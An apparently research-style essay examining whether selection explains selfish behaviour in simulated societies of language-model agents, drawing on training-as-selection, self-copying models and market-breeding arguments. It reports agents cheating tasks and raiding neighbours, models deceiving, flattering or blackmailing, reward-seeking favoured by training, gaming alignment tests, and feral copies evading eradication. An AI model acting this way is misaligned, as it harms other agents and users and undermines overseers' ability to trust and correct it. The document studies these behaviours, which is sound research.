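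Finally, cultural selection requires rival tactics. Cheating and honest work were alternatives in Vaid's task, since an agent could submit only one solution. But honest code could never pass, so the experiment did not show one working tactic displacing another. A better test would give agents two working ways to get food, such as raiding and trading, and track whether one gains users as the other loses them. On this evidence, cheating seems to have spread mostly by contagion, though its success also had some effect.

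Some researchers would still call this cultural selection, because agents copy a tactic more often when it is easy to understand or seems permitted. That use of the term is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that competition for resources favoured selfishness. An experimenter could test that claim by making raids unprofitable while leaving them visible. If raids had spread because they were profitable, agents should drop them for something better, whereas exposure alone should keep agents copying raids for as long as they can see them.

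## Look for selection outside the run: training, copied weights and markets

Even if the tests so far are right, selection may still explain the agents' selfishness, because it could have acted before the simulation began. A run in which no agent reproduces is no evidence against this earlier selection.

Before the run, selection could have acted on the people who wrote the training text, on the model's answers during training, on copies of the weights, or on whole models as developers and users chose between them. Its effects reach the agents only through the weights and sometimes a tuned prompt, and in most societies every agent gets the same ones. Earlier selection might explain why a fresh agent attacks in 20% of encounters. It can't explain why the rate climbs to 50% by the tenth month, or why one agent raids while a neighbour with the same weights and prompt trades.

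### What human writing carries over

Natural selection shaped human beings, who wrote the text that language models learned from. Pasichnyk, who built the Survival Arena, calls this legacy "genetic memory", but the phrase conflates two processes. Selection acted on people through reproduction, whereas models learned from a written record of how people behave and how they imagine one another behaving. That record has its own biases, since people write far more about murders and sieges than about neighbours who share a well.

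The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that deception and blackmail by current models are largely a by-product of their talent for continuing a story. Models learned from text by people who lie when lying makes sense, so they write lies in situations where a person would. Boudry borrows an example from the AI researcher Séb Krier: a model in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will profess undying love in a romance. On this account, a starving agent would attack because starving characters do. The drop in GPT-4o's attacks under the game prompt fits this explanation, though that drop was weak evidence.

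Human evolution is a poor explanation of differences between models, however. All the models in Masumori and Ikegami's starvation trials learned from human writing, yet GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. People evolved to do both, so this shared source may explain why the models can raid and share, but not why one raids where another shares. The obvious candidate for explaining that is the later stages of training, which differ between models.

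### Training as selection among answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a program or a person scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. People often say that this process "selects" for certain behaviour. One could object that there is only one model, that it has no offspring, and that the process looks more like a child learning than a species evolving.

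Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, get round the objection by choosing a different population. Its members are not models but pairs of a question and an answer, each with the probability that it comes up. Let s be a pair's score for some trait, such as flattery, and let T be the average of s over all pairs, weighted by probability. Let ω be a pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. It does the job that the number of offspring did for agents. Because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, the average of ω is exactly 1, and the change in the trait is

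ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

which is the Price equation again, with average fitness equal to 1. If 40% of a model's replies mislead the customer, and a training step multiplies the probability of misleading replies by 1.1 on average, the covariance is 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.04, and the next version misleads 44% of the time. The second term is zero for any trait that one can read off the text, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It need not be zero for something measured inside the model, since training can change how the model represents the same answer.

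Selection for one trait can also make other traits more common. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in training "trait hitchhiking". To produce it deliberately, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question included a remark that another person had suggested one of the four. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right between sets of runs.

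After 100 rounds of training, the models answered questions that came with wrong suggestions. None of the runs had rewarded deference itself, but models that had trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time ignored them, as did models trained without any. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, which is presumably why deferring to it brought no advantage.

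The researchers also estimated the covariance at every step, and the running total came within 0.033 of the change they measured directly. The equation follows from definitions, so this match shows that they sampled enough answers, not that the reward caused the change. Comparing the runs does show that the reward caused it, because the arithmetic problems were the same and only the suggestions differed. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation is a method of accounting and cannot forecast where a training run will go.

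A second simulation replaced the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, so that everything could be calculated exactly. A trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. It did not change when no action had it. Survivor sorting has a similar limit, since it cannot go beyond the traits present among the founders.

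Selfishness could spread through training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for the goods it brings home, and in the training tasks the agents that bring home the most also tend to cheat their trading partners. Cheating will then increase even though the developer doesn't reward it directly. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a fairly similar case. El and Zou tuned models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users, and the models became both more successful and more dishonest. For example, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing.

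A more general worry is that training favours seeking reward itself. A habit that earns reward in only one kind of task gets reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards gets reinforced in every task. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to become dominant when training is more diverse. In the model, more diversity can offset a lower starting rate of reward-seeking, and each tenfold drop in that rate requires diversity to increase by roughly the same factor.

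*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has since treated the subject formally. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a way of measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common, and the researchers report checking it on several training set-ups. Their framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Seeking reward is different from being selfish towards other agents, but the two might look the same in a sandbox if the simulator reports each agent's energy at every step and the model treats that number as its score.

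None of this makes a training run a competition between models. The main theorem of Dalla Riva (2026), *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, concerns a single model. To predict text as well as possible, the model must track only those differences between situations that change what comes next somewhere in the training text. Ignoring other differences does not worsen prediction, and a pressure towards simplicity will tend to make the model ignore them. Dalla Riva says explicitly that this describes the target of training, not the path of a run. Selection between models appears in a later extension, which holds only if one assumes heredity, variation and selection among lineages of models.

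The theorem suggests that an agent could also look greedy without any pressure for selfishness. If nothing in a model's training ever depended on whether a stock of fish belonged to everyone or to no one, the model may treat the two cases alike and overfish the shared lake. Dalla Riva also proves that prompts cannot add to the distinctions a model with fixed weights can make, so no amount of memory built up during the run would fill this gap.

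Training can count as selection if we say what the population is. It selects among answers, and every agent that runs on the finished model gets the result.

### Copying the weights

Models could also reproduce more literally, by copying themselves. Exact copies of a weight file cannot evolve, but Hintze also tested copying with errors, using models small enough (about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters) to rebuild from scratch in every generation. Each offspring learns from a text its parent writes, and the parent sometimes makes mistakes because it writes by sampling.

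At first, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring in three successive generations were exact copies, and every altered one failed to reproduce. When Hintze added a stretch of text that did nothing, a harmless change appeared there and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, so the variation was heritable. In further experiments, selection made the models better at copying themselves, and one lineage learned to play a simple block-catching game perfectly. Parts of the text that were not under selection drifted.

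Populations that copied their weights directly, with random changes, did much worse. Hintze ran them for up to 5,000 generations, starting from a 50% success rate at the game, and their average never exceeded 57 to 60%. Most random changes to the weights damaged the ability to copy. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and twelve survived by disabling their own mutation, after which they copied themselves perfectly. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which any child identical to its parent had zero fitness, and all of them went extinct.

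With real language models, teaching each new generation takes a lot of computing time. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available, teach a newly built copy of itself by generating text for it to learn from. Two billion tokens (word fragments) took about two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a consumer graphics card. On standard tests, the child then beat guessing by roughly a third as much as its parent did. A population of 100 better-taught children would occupy one such card for about four and a half years. Copying the weights and then retraining each copy on data that it inherits would take less computing. Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification but did not test it.

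These models are far too simple to hoard or share, so the study offers no direct evidence about greed in a sandbox. Its closest result is a sterile variant that took almost nothing to produce and drove its population extinct. The variant may resemble a parasite, but it is very different from an agent that robs its neighbour.

Selection can still occur when models copy themselves exactly. If two companies' models both copied their own files perfectly and the greedier one left more copies, it would spread as the selfish prompts did in the ten-agent example. Hintze's conclusion applies to the descendants of a single model. Companies already run many identical instances of popular models, and the number depends on human customers.

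### Developers and users as breeders

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this competition meets Lewontin's three conditions because models differ, developers build new models on what worked in old ones, and successful models spread. He expects this to produce selfish systems, and he expects evolution to favour AIs over humans.

Boudry recounts the answer he and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich gave in a 2025 paper, *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that selection is happening, but point out that breeding poodles also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, and the result depends on which traits the breeder wants and who controls reproduction. AI companies, regulators and customers want obedient, helpful systems, so selection should make models tame. They would expect selfishness only if models copied themselves without any human deciding which copies survive.

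Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (2026), writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, draw nearly the same line. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which the criteria emerge on their own. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites evolved in it, and then parasites of those parasites. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry dispute how safe breeding is and how long it will last. Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them, so the account that follows relies on one side of the dispute.

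Müller and colleagues mainly object that farm animals are a misleading comparison. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans keep control, whereas nobody bred cows to be cleverer than farmers. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This reply seems weak because a chess program can only choose moves, so it has never had an opportunity to resist anybody. Chess computers can show that skill and a wish to dominate are different things, which was Boudry's underlying claim, but they provide little evidence about agents that can spend money or run code.

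They also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and even if the original company selects for docility, platforms downstream may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry accepts these facts but argues that breeding doesn't need central control. Countless farmers bred medieval crop varieties without it, and many breeders with different tastes should pull models in different directions, as they did with dogs. A model that a fraudster has tuned for fraud may do great harm, but calling it selfish adds nothing because the purpose is the fraudster's, just as cigarette companies, not tobacco plants, are responsible for addictive cigarettes.

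Selection for serving one person ruthlessly could look like ordinary selfishness in a sandbox experiment. Boudry's argument has some merit under the definition used here, because a selfish act benefits the actor and the fraud benefits the fraudster. But if the same model shares a lake with four others and is told nothing about an owner, it may well take as much fish as it can, and the log will show an agent that gained at the others' expense.

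The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. In this system, a program keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it moving towards an ecosystem because the search is open-ended and improves the agents' ability to modify code, including their own. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it has descendants. Boudry seems right about who controls reproduction, but whether human-chosen tests are enough to keep the outcome tame is a separate question.

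The results on training count against the reassuring half of the argument. Belyaev controlled every mating, but his foxes still developed changes in their ears that he had not selected for. Researchers who trained models on arithmetic controlled the reward completely and chose an innocent one, but their models learned to defer to wrong suggestions. Boudry's position already allows for unwanted by-products, since he counts sycophancy among the annoying results of domestication. Breeders get the traits they select for and any others that come with them. Whether selfishness comes with anything customers want is an empirical question. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where users copied the assistants of peers with higher payoffs, selfishness did come with what users wanted once the games had many players.

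Boudry also gives evidence on the other side. Citing Will Rinehart, he notes that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, partly because companies have to make new models behave before releasing them. When a model turns out to deceive, the company retrains it, so deceptiveness lowers a model's chances of leaving descendants. Boudry describes this incentive fairly, but it works only on misbehaviour that companies catch, and scores can also improve because models have become better at tests rather than better behaved.

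There is much less disagreement about feral models. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to wipe them out would favour the copies best at evading them, as antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees. He thinks some models will probably go feral sooner or later, and he supports measures against it. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world.

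### When the market's tastes vary

In the selection model that *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adapts from Brennan and Lo (2011), the market can reward different objectives, whereas both camps tend to talk as if it rewarded only one. A "lineage" in this model is all the deployed copies of a model family, or the successive versions of an agent. Every copy in a lineage inherits the same policy, which sets how often it favours one objective over another in a given situation. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation without knowing which objective will be rewarded.

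Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that a copy can bargain hard or fairly, that customers reward hard bargaining in 70% of generations and fairness in the other 30%, and that a copy leaves two copies if it made the rewarded choice and none if it did not. If a fraction f of a lineage bargains hard, the lineage multiplies by 2f in the first kind of generation and by 2(1 − f) in the second. Its long-run growth per generation is

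2 × f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3

The lineage grows fastest at f = 0.7, by about 9% a generation, and shrinks by about 7% a generation at f = 0.9. A lineage that always bargains hard does best until the first generation that rewards fairness, when it disappears.

A market of this kind favours a model that is selfish some of the time. Two copies of it in a sandbox might behave in opposite ways, but they would differ by chance, not inheritance, because both have the same f. The heritable differences are between lineages, and a simulation that runs every agent on one model contains only one lineage, so an experimenter has to compare model families to see any of these differences.

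### What could link a sandbox result to earlier selection

Each of these histories predicts something that a researcher could check, mostly by giving the fresh-agent test described earlier to more than one model.

| Where selection may have acted | What it could explain in a sandbox | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| On humans, by way of their writing | Why raiding, revenge and sharing are all in the repertoire | Models trained without stories of famine and survival raid less as fresh agents |
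| On answers during training | How often a fresh agent acts selfishly | The rate rises from one saved version of the model to the next, and a different reward changes the rise |
| On copies of the weights | Nothing, if every agent runs on one fixed model | A record of copies that differ, with the selfish ones leaving more |
| On models, through developers and users | Why the popular models that researchers test are selfish | Usage figures and selfishness scores for several models over several releases |

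Training is the most practical place to test for selection, at least for a developer. Many developers save versions of a model during training, and running the simulation with each version would show when the attacks began. If the version from before reinforcement learning already attacks as often as the finished one, the most likely source is the text the model first learned from. If attacks appear only afterwards, a second training run with a different reward would show whether the reward was responsible. Outsiders can do a rougher version of this test with open models, because companies often publish the weights from before and after the later stages of training. A model that has only learned to predict text may not follow the simulator's rules very well, which could explain some of the difference.

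Measuring selection by the market requires data on how each model's share of use changes and on how its behaviour changes. The Price equation separates the two effects. Suppose two models have equal shares of all users, and in the famine test model A attacks 10% of the time and model B 40%, so the average weighted by use is 25%. A year later, A has 30% of users and B has 70%. If neither model has changed, the average is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. The selection term is +6 percentage points, which would seem to support Hendrycks. If B's developer has retrained it and it now attacks 20% of the time, the average is instead 17%, because the transmission term of 0.7 × (−20) = −14 points outweighs the selection term.

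In that hypothetical year, users moved to the more aggressive model while the typical model in use became less aggressive. Usage figures alone would support Hendrycks, and test scores alone would support Boudry. Neither would show whether users moved to B because it was more aggressive, since B might also be cheaper or better at writing code. Testing this would require comparing models that are alike in price and ability but differ in how they treat other agents.

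## Set up a society in which selection can act

Market shares and saved versions of a model give only indirect evidence of selection. To watch selection act on agents, a researcher has to build a society that meets Lewontin's conditions. The researcher must decide what newcomers inherit and how accurately, where new variants come from, which agents get copied, what payoff selfishness brings, and how many agents and generations to run. For most of these decisions, the more realistic option makes it harder to work out afterwards what happened.

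Four published societies let selection act in quite different ways. In the earliest, from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents play a 12-round donor game. In each round, half the agents decide how much of their resources to give away, and each recipient gets twice what its donor gave. The six richest agents stay on and advise six newcomers. The other three societies are the grid world of *TerraLingua*, Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer band, and Willis and colleagues' 512 simulated users, who copy peers with higher payoffs.

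| Society | What newcomers inherit | Source of new variants | Who gets copied | Agents | Length | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' written strategies | Randomness in the model's writing | The richest half | 12 | 10 generations | 5 per model |
| *TerraLingua* | Seven personality scores and a fertility score | Random changes to the scores | Any agent that can spare 50 units of energy and wants offspring | 20 at the start | Up to 3,000 steps | 5 per condition |
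| Zhou and colleagues | One of four moral types | None | Any agent that is old and healthy enough and wants offspring | 8 at the start | 80 steps | 8 or 4 per setting |
| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and attitude | Rare random swaps | Peers, with better-paid ones more likely | 512 | 2,000 generations | 100 per game and group size |

### What newcomers inherit

Written advice is the most open-ended thing to pass on, because a text can describe a strategy that no earlier agent had. In the donor game, one first-generation agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to start by giving away 40% of its resources and then to match the average of the last three donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent planned to start at 62%, to weight those three donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, and to give less to anyone who had recently given under 24%. Written strategies cannot be averaged, so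 Vallinder and Hughes tracked how much the agents gave. This is also the better measure, since an agent may not follow its strategy.

Personality scores are much easier to follow. Each agent in *TerraLingua* has seven, ranging from −1 to 1, and its prompt explains both ends of each scale. An agreeableness of −1, for example, means tough-minded, critical and aggressive. *TerraLingua* adds honesty and dominance to psychology's standard five traits, partly because trained models tend to be cooperative by default. Since each newcomer has exactly one parent, anyone with the scores and the family tree could calculate both terms of the Price equation for every trait.

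The researchers followed how long populations lasted, which behaviours another model found in the logs, and what texts the agents left behind, but they give no average score for any trait at any point in a run. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether low agreeableness or high dominance spread, or whether selfishness rose or fell. The researchers have published their code and data, so it may be possible to work out these averages.

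It would also be worth checking whether the scores affect behaviour. In a printed example, an agent with an agreeableness of −0.825 and a dominance of 0.866 takes 10 units of energy from a neighbour, then 20 more from the same neighbour. It behaves as one would expect from those scores, but this is only one case. Running the fresh-agent test with high and low scores would settle the question.

A less obvious risk of inheriting everything from one parent is that all eight scores are passed on together. One of them is fertility, and the prompt describes a high value as an extremely strong desire to reproduce. A founder with high fertility and low agreeableness could fill the population with disagreeable descendants even if aggression gave them no advantage. Belyaev's foxes showed this kind of hitchhiking. Giving each newcomer two parents and drawing each score from one of them at random would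 gradually break up such combinations.

Labels, such as a moral type or an attitude, are simpler still, because they are easy to count and to copy exactly. But a society with four types can only become some mixture of those four. Willis and colleagues also let users copy the choice of model, which brings all of the model's other traits with it, including how well it plays. Selection for GPT-5.4 Mini may therefore be selection for good arithmetic. Agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* inherit a whole prompt, which lies somewhere between a label and free text. Inheriting weights takes far more computing, as Hintze's experiments showed.

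Newcomers can also inherit things the designer didn't intend to be heritable. A parent in *TerraLingua* uses 50 units of energy to reproduce and can give its child any energy it has left. The child of a successful thief may therefore start with more energy than others, and high energy could run in families whether or not thieving does. Giving every newcomer the same starting energy and a random location removes this problem but makes the society somewhat less realistic.

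### How faithful the copying is

Zhou and colleagues had each agent inherit its parent's moral type exactly, with no mutation and no way to learn a different type. This makes the results easy to interpret, but a type that dies out cannot return, and no type can improve.

The copying in *TerraLingua* is looser. At birth, each score has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. Counting the scores that don't change, the standard deviation of the change is about 0.21. Founders' scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so children resemble their parents closely. But the changes add up over generations. After seven or eight births, a descendant's score typically differs from its founder's by about as much as the founders' scores differed from their average.

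The simulator limits scores to between −1 and 1, so a parent with a dominance of 1 can have less dominant children but not more dominant ones. Its children score 0.94 on average. This is a small *mutation bias*, a tendency of copying to push a trait in one direction regardless of which agents are copied. Here it pushes extreme scores back towards the middle, and selection for ruthlessness would have to overcome it.

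In the society of 512 users, a user who imitates a peer copies the peer's model and attitude but not its strategy, even if the peer earned well because of one unusually clever program. The imitator instead draws a new strategy at random from the 512 that this model wrote under that attitude. Willis and colleagues chose this design because real users would know which assistant a friend uses but not what it does internally. The design prevents one lucky strategy from taking over. It also means that only differences between the averages of the six combinations of model and attitude are heritable, so selection cannot refine a strategy step by step.

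The donor game departs furthest from having one parent per child. Each newcomer reads the strategies and scores of all six survivors and is prompted to modify this advice, so in effect it has six parents. All six newcomers in a generation read the same advice, so the differences between them come almost entirely from random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. If one survivor was much greedier than the others, its strategy is still only one of the six that every newcomer reads. A study meant mainly to measure inheritance would do better to give each newcomer one survivor's text and record which survivor it came from.

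### Where new variants come from

Variation can come from random changes or from a language model that rewrites strategies. Random changes like those in *TerraLingua* have a known size and, except near a trait's limits, no preferred direction, but most only strengthen or weaken a trait slightly. A language model can produce a new strategy, but it may produce some kinds of strategy more often than others, and then the population can change without selection.

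Vallinder and Hughes ran into this difficulty. In their experiments, average final resources, which rise when agents give more, increased over the generations in societies running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five societies running on GPT-4o, and showed little lasting improvement in those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run of each model, the average share of resources that agents gave away changed by +4.35% a generation for Claude, +1.23% for Gemini and −1.65% for GPT-4o.

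Vallinder and Hughes thought selection had only a weak effect on how generous Claude and GPT-4o agents became. Claude agents were more generous from the start, although not by much compared with Gemini. They may also have been better at refusing stingy partners, which would have made generous agents more likely to survive. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. This happened in two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

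Their remaining explanation is that the rewriting itself shifted strategies in a particular direction. Newcomers were often more generous than the survivors who advised them when the model was Claude, and less generous when it was GPT-4o. If this explanation is right, the stinginess of GPT-4o societies came mostly from how GPT-4o rewrote the advice, and selection played little or no part. The researchers did not test this, but suggested comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population. Without that test, the study shows that cooperation changed across generations but doesn't establish why.

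Initial conditions also mattered. Only three of the five Claude runs became cooperative. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes guess that there is a threshold of early cooperation below which a society cannot recover. Five runs are not many for finding a threshold, but they show that a single run could have ended with or without cooperation.

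### Who gets copied

Keeping the richest half is simple and produces strong selection, but it makes survival depend on an agent's rank rather than its wealth. When an agent gives away 5 units, it loses 5 and the recipient, a rival for one of the six places, gains 10. In a society of 12, enriching a rival noticeably adds to the disadvantage of giving, though it would hardly matter in a society of several hundred. A designer who wants to know whether selfishness is an advantage in general, and not just in small tournaments, should make the number of copies of each agent depend on its earnings.

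Chance differences in position can also decide who wins. In the donor game, whoever receives in the last round ends up ahead of whoever gives, even if everyone follows the same strategy. Vallinder and Hughes therefore had each generation play twice, so that every agent was a last-round recipient once, and averaged the scores. However, their system prompt includes an instruction to maximise units and the rule that the best-performing half will survive. An agent may hold back resources in the first generation because of this prompt, before any selection has occurred. Leaving the survival rule out would separate its effect on behaviour from the effect of selection.

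Imitation lets the designer choose how strong selection is. Willis and colleagues used the copying formula given earlier, with earnings scaled from 0 to 1 and a sensitivity of 1. A user then has a 52.5% chance of copying a peer who earned 0.1 more and a 47.5% chance of copying one who earned 0.1 less. These chances are nearly even, so selection is weak and has to work over many generations.

Agents can also decide when to reproduce, as they do in *TerraLingua* and among the hunter-gatherers. This is closest to nature because nobody ranks the agents, but it makes reproduction depend on what the agents choose to do. When the *TerraLingua* prompt urged agents to create and innovate, they wrote many texts and rarely had offspring. Those populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than the 100-step lifespan, while the standard version lasted 1,671. Even with perfect inheritance, a society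 can fail to evolve because one paragraph in the prompt leads its agents to neglect reproduction.

Among the hunter-gatherers, the types that lasted depended on the conditions. Zhou and colleagues ran four settings, and the 20 runs divide up like this, by the number in which each type survived:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
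| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents did badly partly because they attacked each other. When food was scarce, some killed other selfish agents, reasoning that such neighbours would never help and would compete for food. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish agents. These killings were rare, however, and the study does not show how many selfish lineages ended this way.

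The other moral types could also see who was selfish, since every setting but the last showed each agent's type to the others. In the last setting, which hid the types, selfish agents did worse, surviving in none of the four runs. According to the researchers, the selfish agents' aggression soon revealed that they were selfish.

The table is weaker evidence against selfishness than the paper's summary suggests. In two settings, selfish agents survived in one of four runs and kin-focused agents in none, so the data don't show which type fared worse. The paper's ethics discussion warns that selfish agents may win when communication is difficult, yet in the setting with less time to talk they survived in fewer runs than the universal and reciprocal types. The table also treats one surviving agent the same as a large group of survivors. Counts of each type in each generation would have allowed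 a proper calculation of selection. Reassuringly, kin-focused agents were also the most frequent survivors in the standard setting when the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen-3.5 or Kimi-K2.5.

### When selfishness pays

Inheritance and variation let selection act, but the payoffs decide which way it pushes. The public goods game that Willis and colleagues used makes this easy to calculate. In each round, every player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot doubles, and all n players share it equally, including those who kept their unit. If c players contribute, a player's payoff is

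2c/n, plus 1 if the player kept its unit

If everyone contributes, each player gets 2. If nobody does, each gets 1. But a player who switches from contributing to keeping gains 1 and loses only its own share of the doubled unit, 2/n, so the net gain is 1 − 2/n:

| Group size | Gain from keeping the unit | Own share of the pot lost | Net gain | Loss to the others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
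| 16 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

Keeping the unit is selfish in the sense used here, and the net gain from keeping it is nearly twice as large in a group of 64 as in a group of 4. If the game lasted one round, free-riders would earn more than contributors in any group of more than two, even if people were mixed into random groups.

Cooperation can survive because the game lasts 20 rounds and players respond to one another. Suppose, as a simplified example, that every Collective player contributes in the first round and afterwards contributes only if at least 70% of the others did so in the previous round. In a group of four such players, everyone contributes throughout and earns 40. If a player who never contributes replaces one of them, that player earns 2.5 in the first round. Each of the other three then sees that only two of its three companions (67%) contributed,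 so all three stop, and everyone earns 1 per round from then on. The free-rider finishes with 21.5 and the others with 20.5.

The free-rider earned more than anyone else in its own group but only about half as much as a member of a fully cooperative group. Users in this simulation compare themselves with peers from the whole population, so many of them will meet someone from a cooperative group and have a reason to switch. In a group of 64 with one free-rider, each of the others sees 62 of its 63 companions contributing and keeps contributing, so the free-rider collects 2.97 a round, or about 59 in all. It would take 19 free-riders to make the others stop contributing.

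Chance in how groups form adds to the difference. If 80% of users are Collective, a Collective player in a group of four has a 51% chance that all its companions are Collective too. In a group of 64 the chance is less than one in a million. Under the 70% rule, Collective players in groups of four would earn 30.4 on average and free-riders 21.2, and Collective players stay ahead only while they make up more than about 30% of the population. Vallinder and Hughes suspected a similar threshold in the donor game. In groups of 64, free-riders are ahead whatever the mix.

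The two other games have a similar structure. In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and a player who doesn't contribute also keeps 1. A player's contribution changes the outcome only if the group is otherwise exactly one short. If the others each contribute half the time, this happens 37.5% of the time in a group of 4 and about 10% of the time in a group of 64. Not contributing therefore earns a player 0.25 more on average than contributing in the small group, and 0.80 more in the large one. In the shared-resource game, one player who harvests at the higher rate lowers the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of 4, and by less than 1% in a group of 64.

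The full simulation used the models' own strategies, which are more varied than the 70% rule, and came out the same way. After 2,000 generations, the population looked like this:

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
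| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst total the group could earn to 100% for the best. Results for large groups are poor in both columns. If payoffs had no effect, the Collective share would average about 50%, because random swaps turn Collective users Selfish as often as the reverse. Compared with that baseline, selection in small groups worked only mildly against the Collective attitude in the public goods game, strongly against it in the collective risk game, and slightly in its favour in the shared-resource game.

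Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of Collective users in small groups to *group selection*, in which groups of cooperators do so well that cooperation spreads even though free-riders do better within any mixed group. This is plausible, and the example above shows how it can work. But the results barely changed when each user played 16 games a generation instead of 4, even though more games should average out much of the luck in who meets whom. Players' responses to one another may therefore matter more than lucky groupings.

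The strength of selection matters more. Raising the sensitivity to earnings from 1 to 4 cut the Collective share in groups of 64 to between 3% and 6%. In small groups sharing a resource, it cut the share from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Welfare rose because 87% of users had ended up with the Selfish version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which performs well in small groups even when everyone uses it. In the earlier test on every possible history, these strategies cooperated only 12% of the time, but most of those histories never come up in actual play. Judging by the labels alone, one would conclude that selfishness had taken over, even though the population was managing its resource better than before.

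Besides group size, what agents know about each other and whether they can punish can also affect how they fare. In the donor game, agents see what their partner gave in the previous round and what the partner's partner gave before that, up to three steps back. When Vallinder and Hughes cut this to one step, cooperation grew less among Claude agents. They also let donors spend resources to reduce a recipient's resources by twice as much. Punishment should make stinginess less attractive, but whether a rule makes selfishness unprofitable depends on how the model uses it. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, and their average resources rose substantially. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and made themselves much poorer.

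### How many agents and generations

The share of selfish agents in a small population can change a lot by chance. Suppose that half of N agents are selfish and a simulator picks every parent at random, regardless of behaviour. The selfish share in the next generation will typically differ from 50% by about √(0.25/N). That is 18 percentage points with 8 agents, 14 with 12, 11 with 20, and 2.2 with 512. A society of a dozen agents can therefore go from half selfish to nearly two-thirds selfish in one generation without any selection.

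Running more generations makes selection easier to distinguish from chance, because selection keeps pushing in one direction while chance changes partly cancel. Suppose the selfish users among the 512 earn 0.1 more on the scale from 0 to 1. In the first generation, selection adds about 1.2 percentage points to their share, while chance typically moves it by 2.2, so a short run would show mostly noise. After 25 generations, selection has added about 28 points and chance has typically moved the share by 11.

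By the turnover count used earlier, the ten generations of the donor game amount to only four and a half full turnovers, because they bring 54 newcomers into a population of 12. In a *TerraLingua* run of average length, 1,671 steps with lifespans of 100, a chain of at least 16 births must link the founders to the last survivors. That is enough for selection to have some effect, so it is all the more unfortunate that the trait averages are missing.

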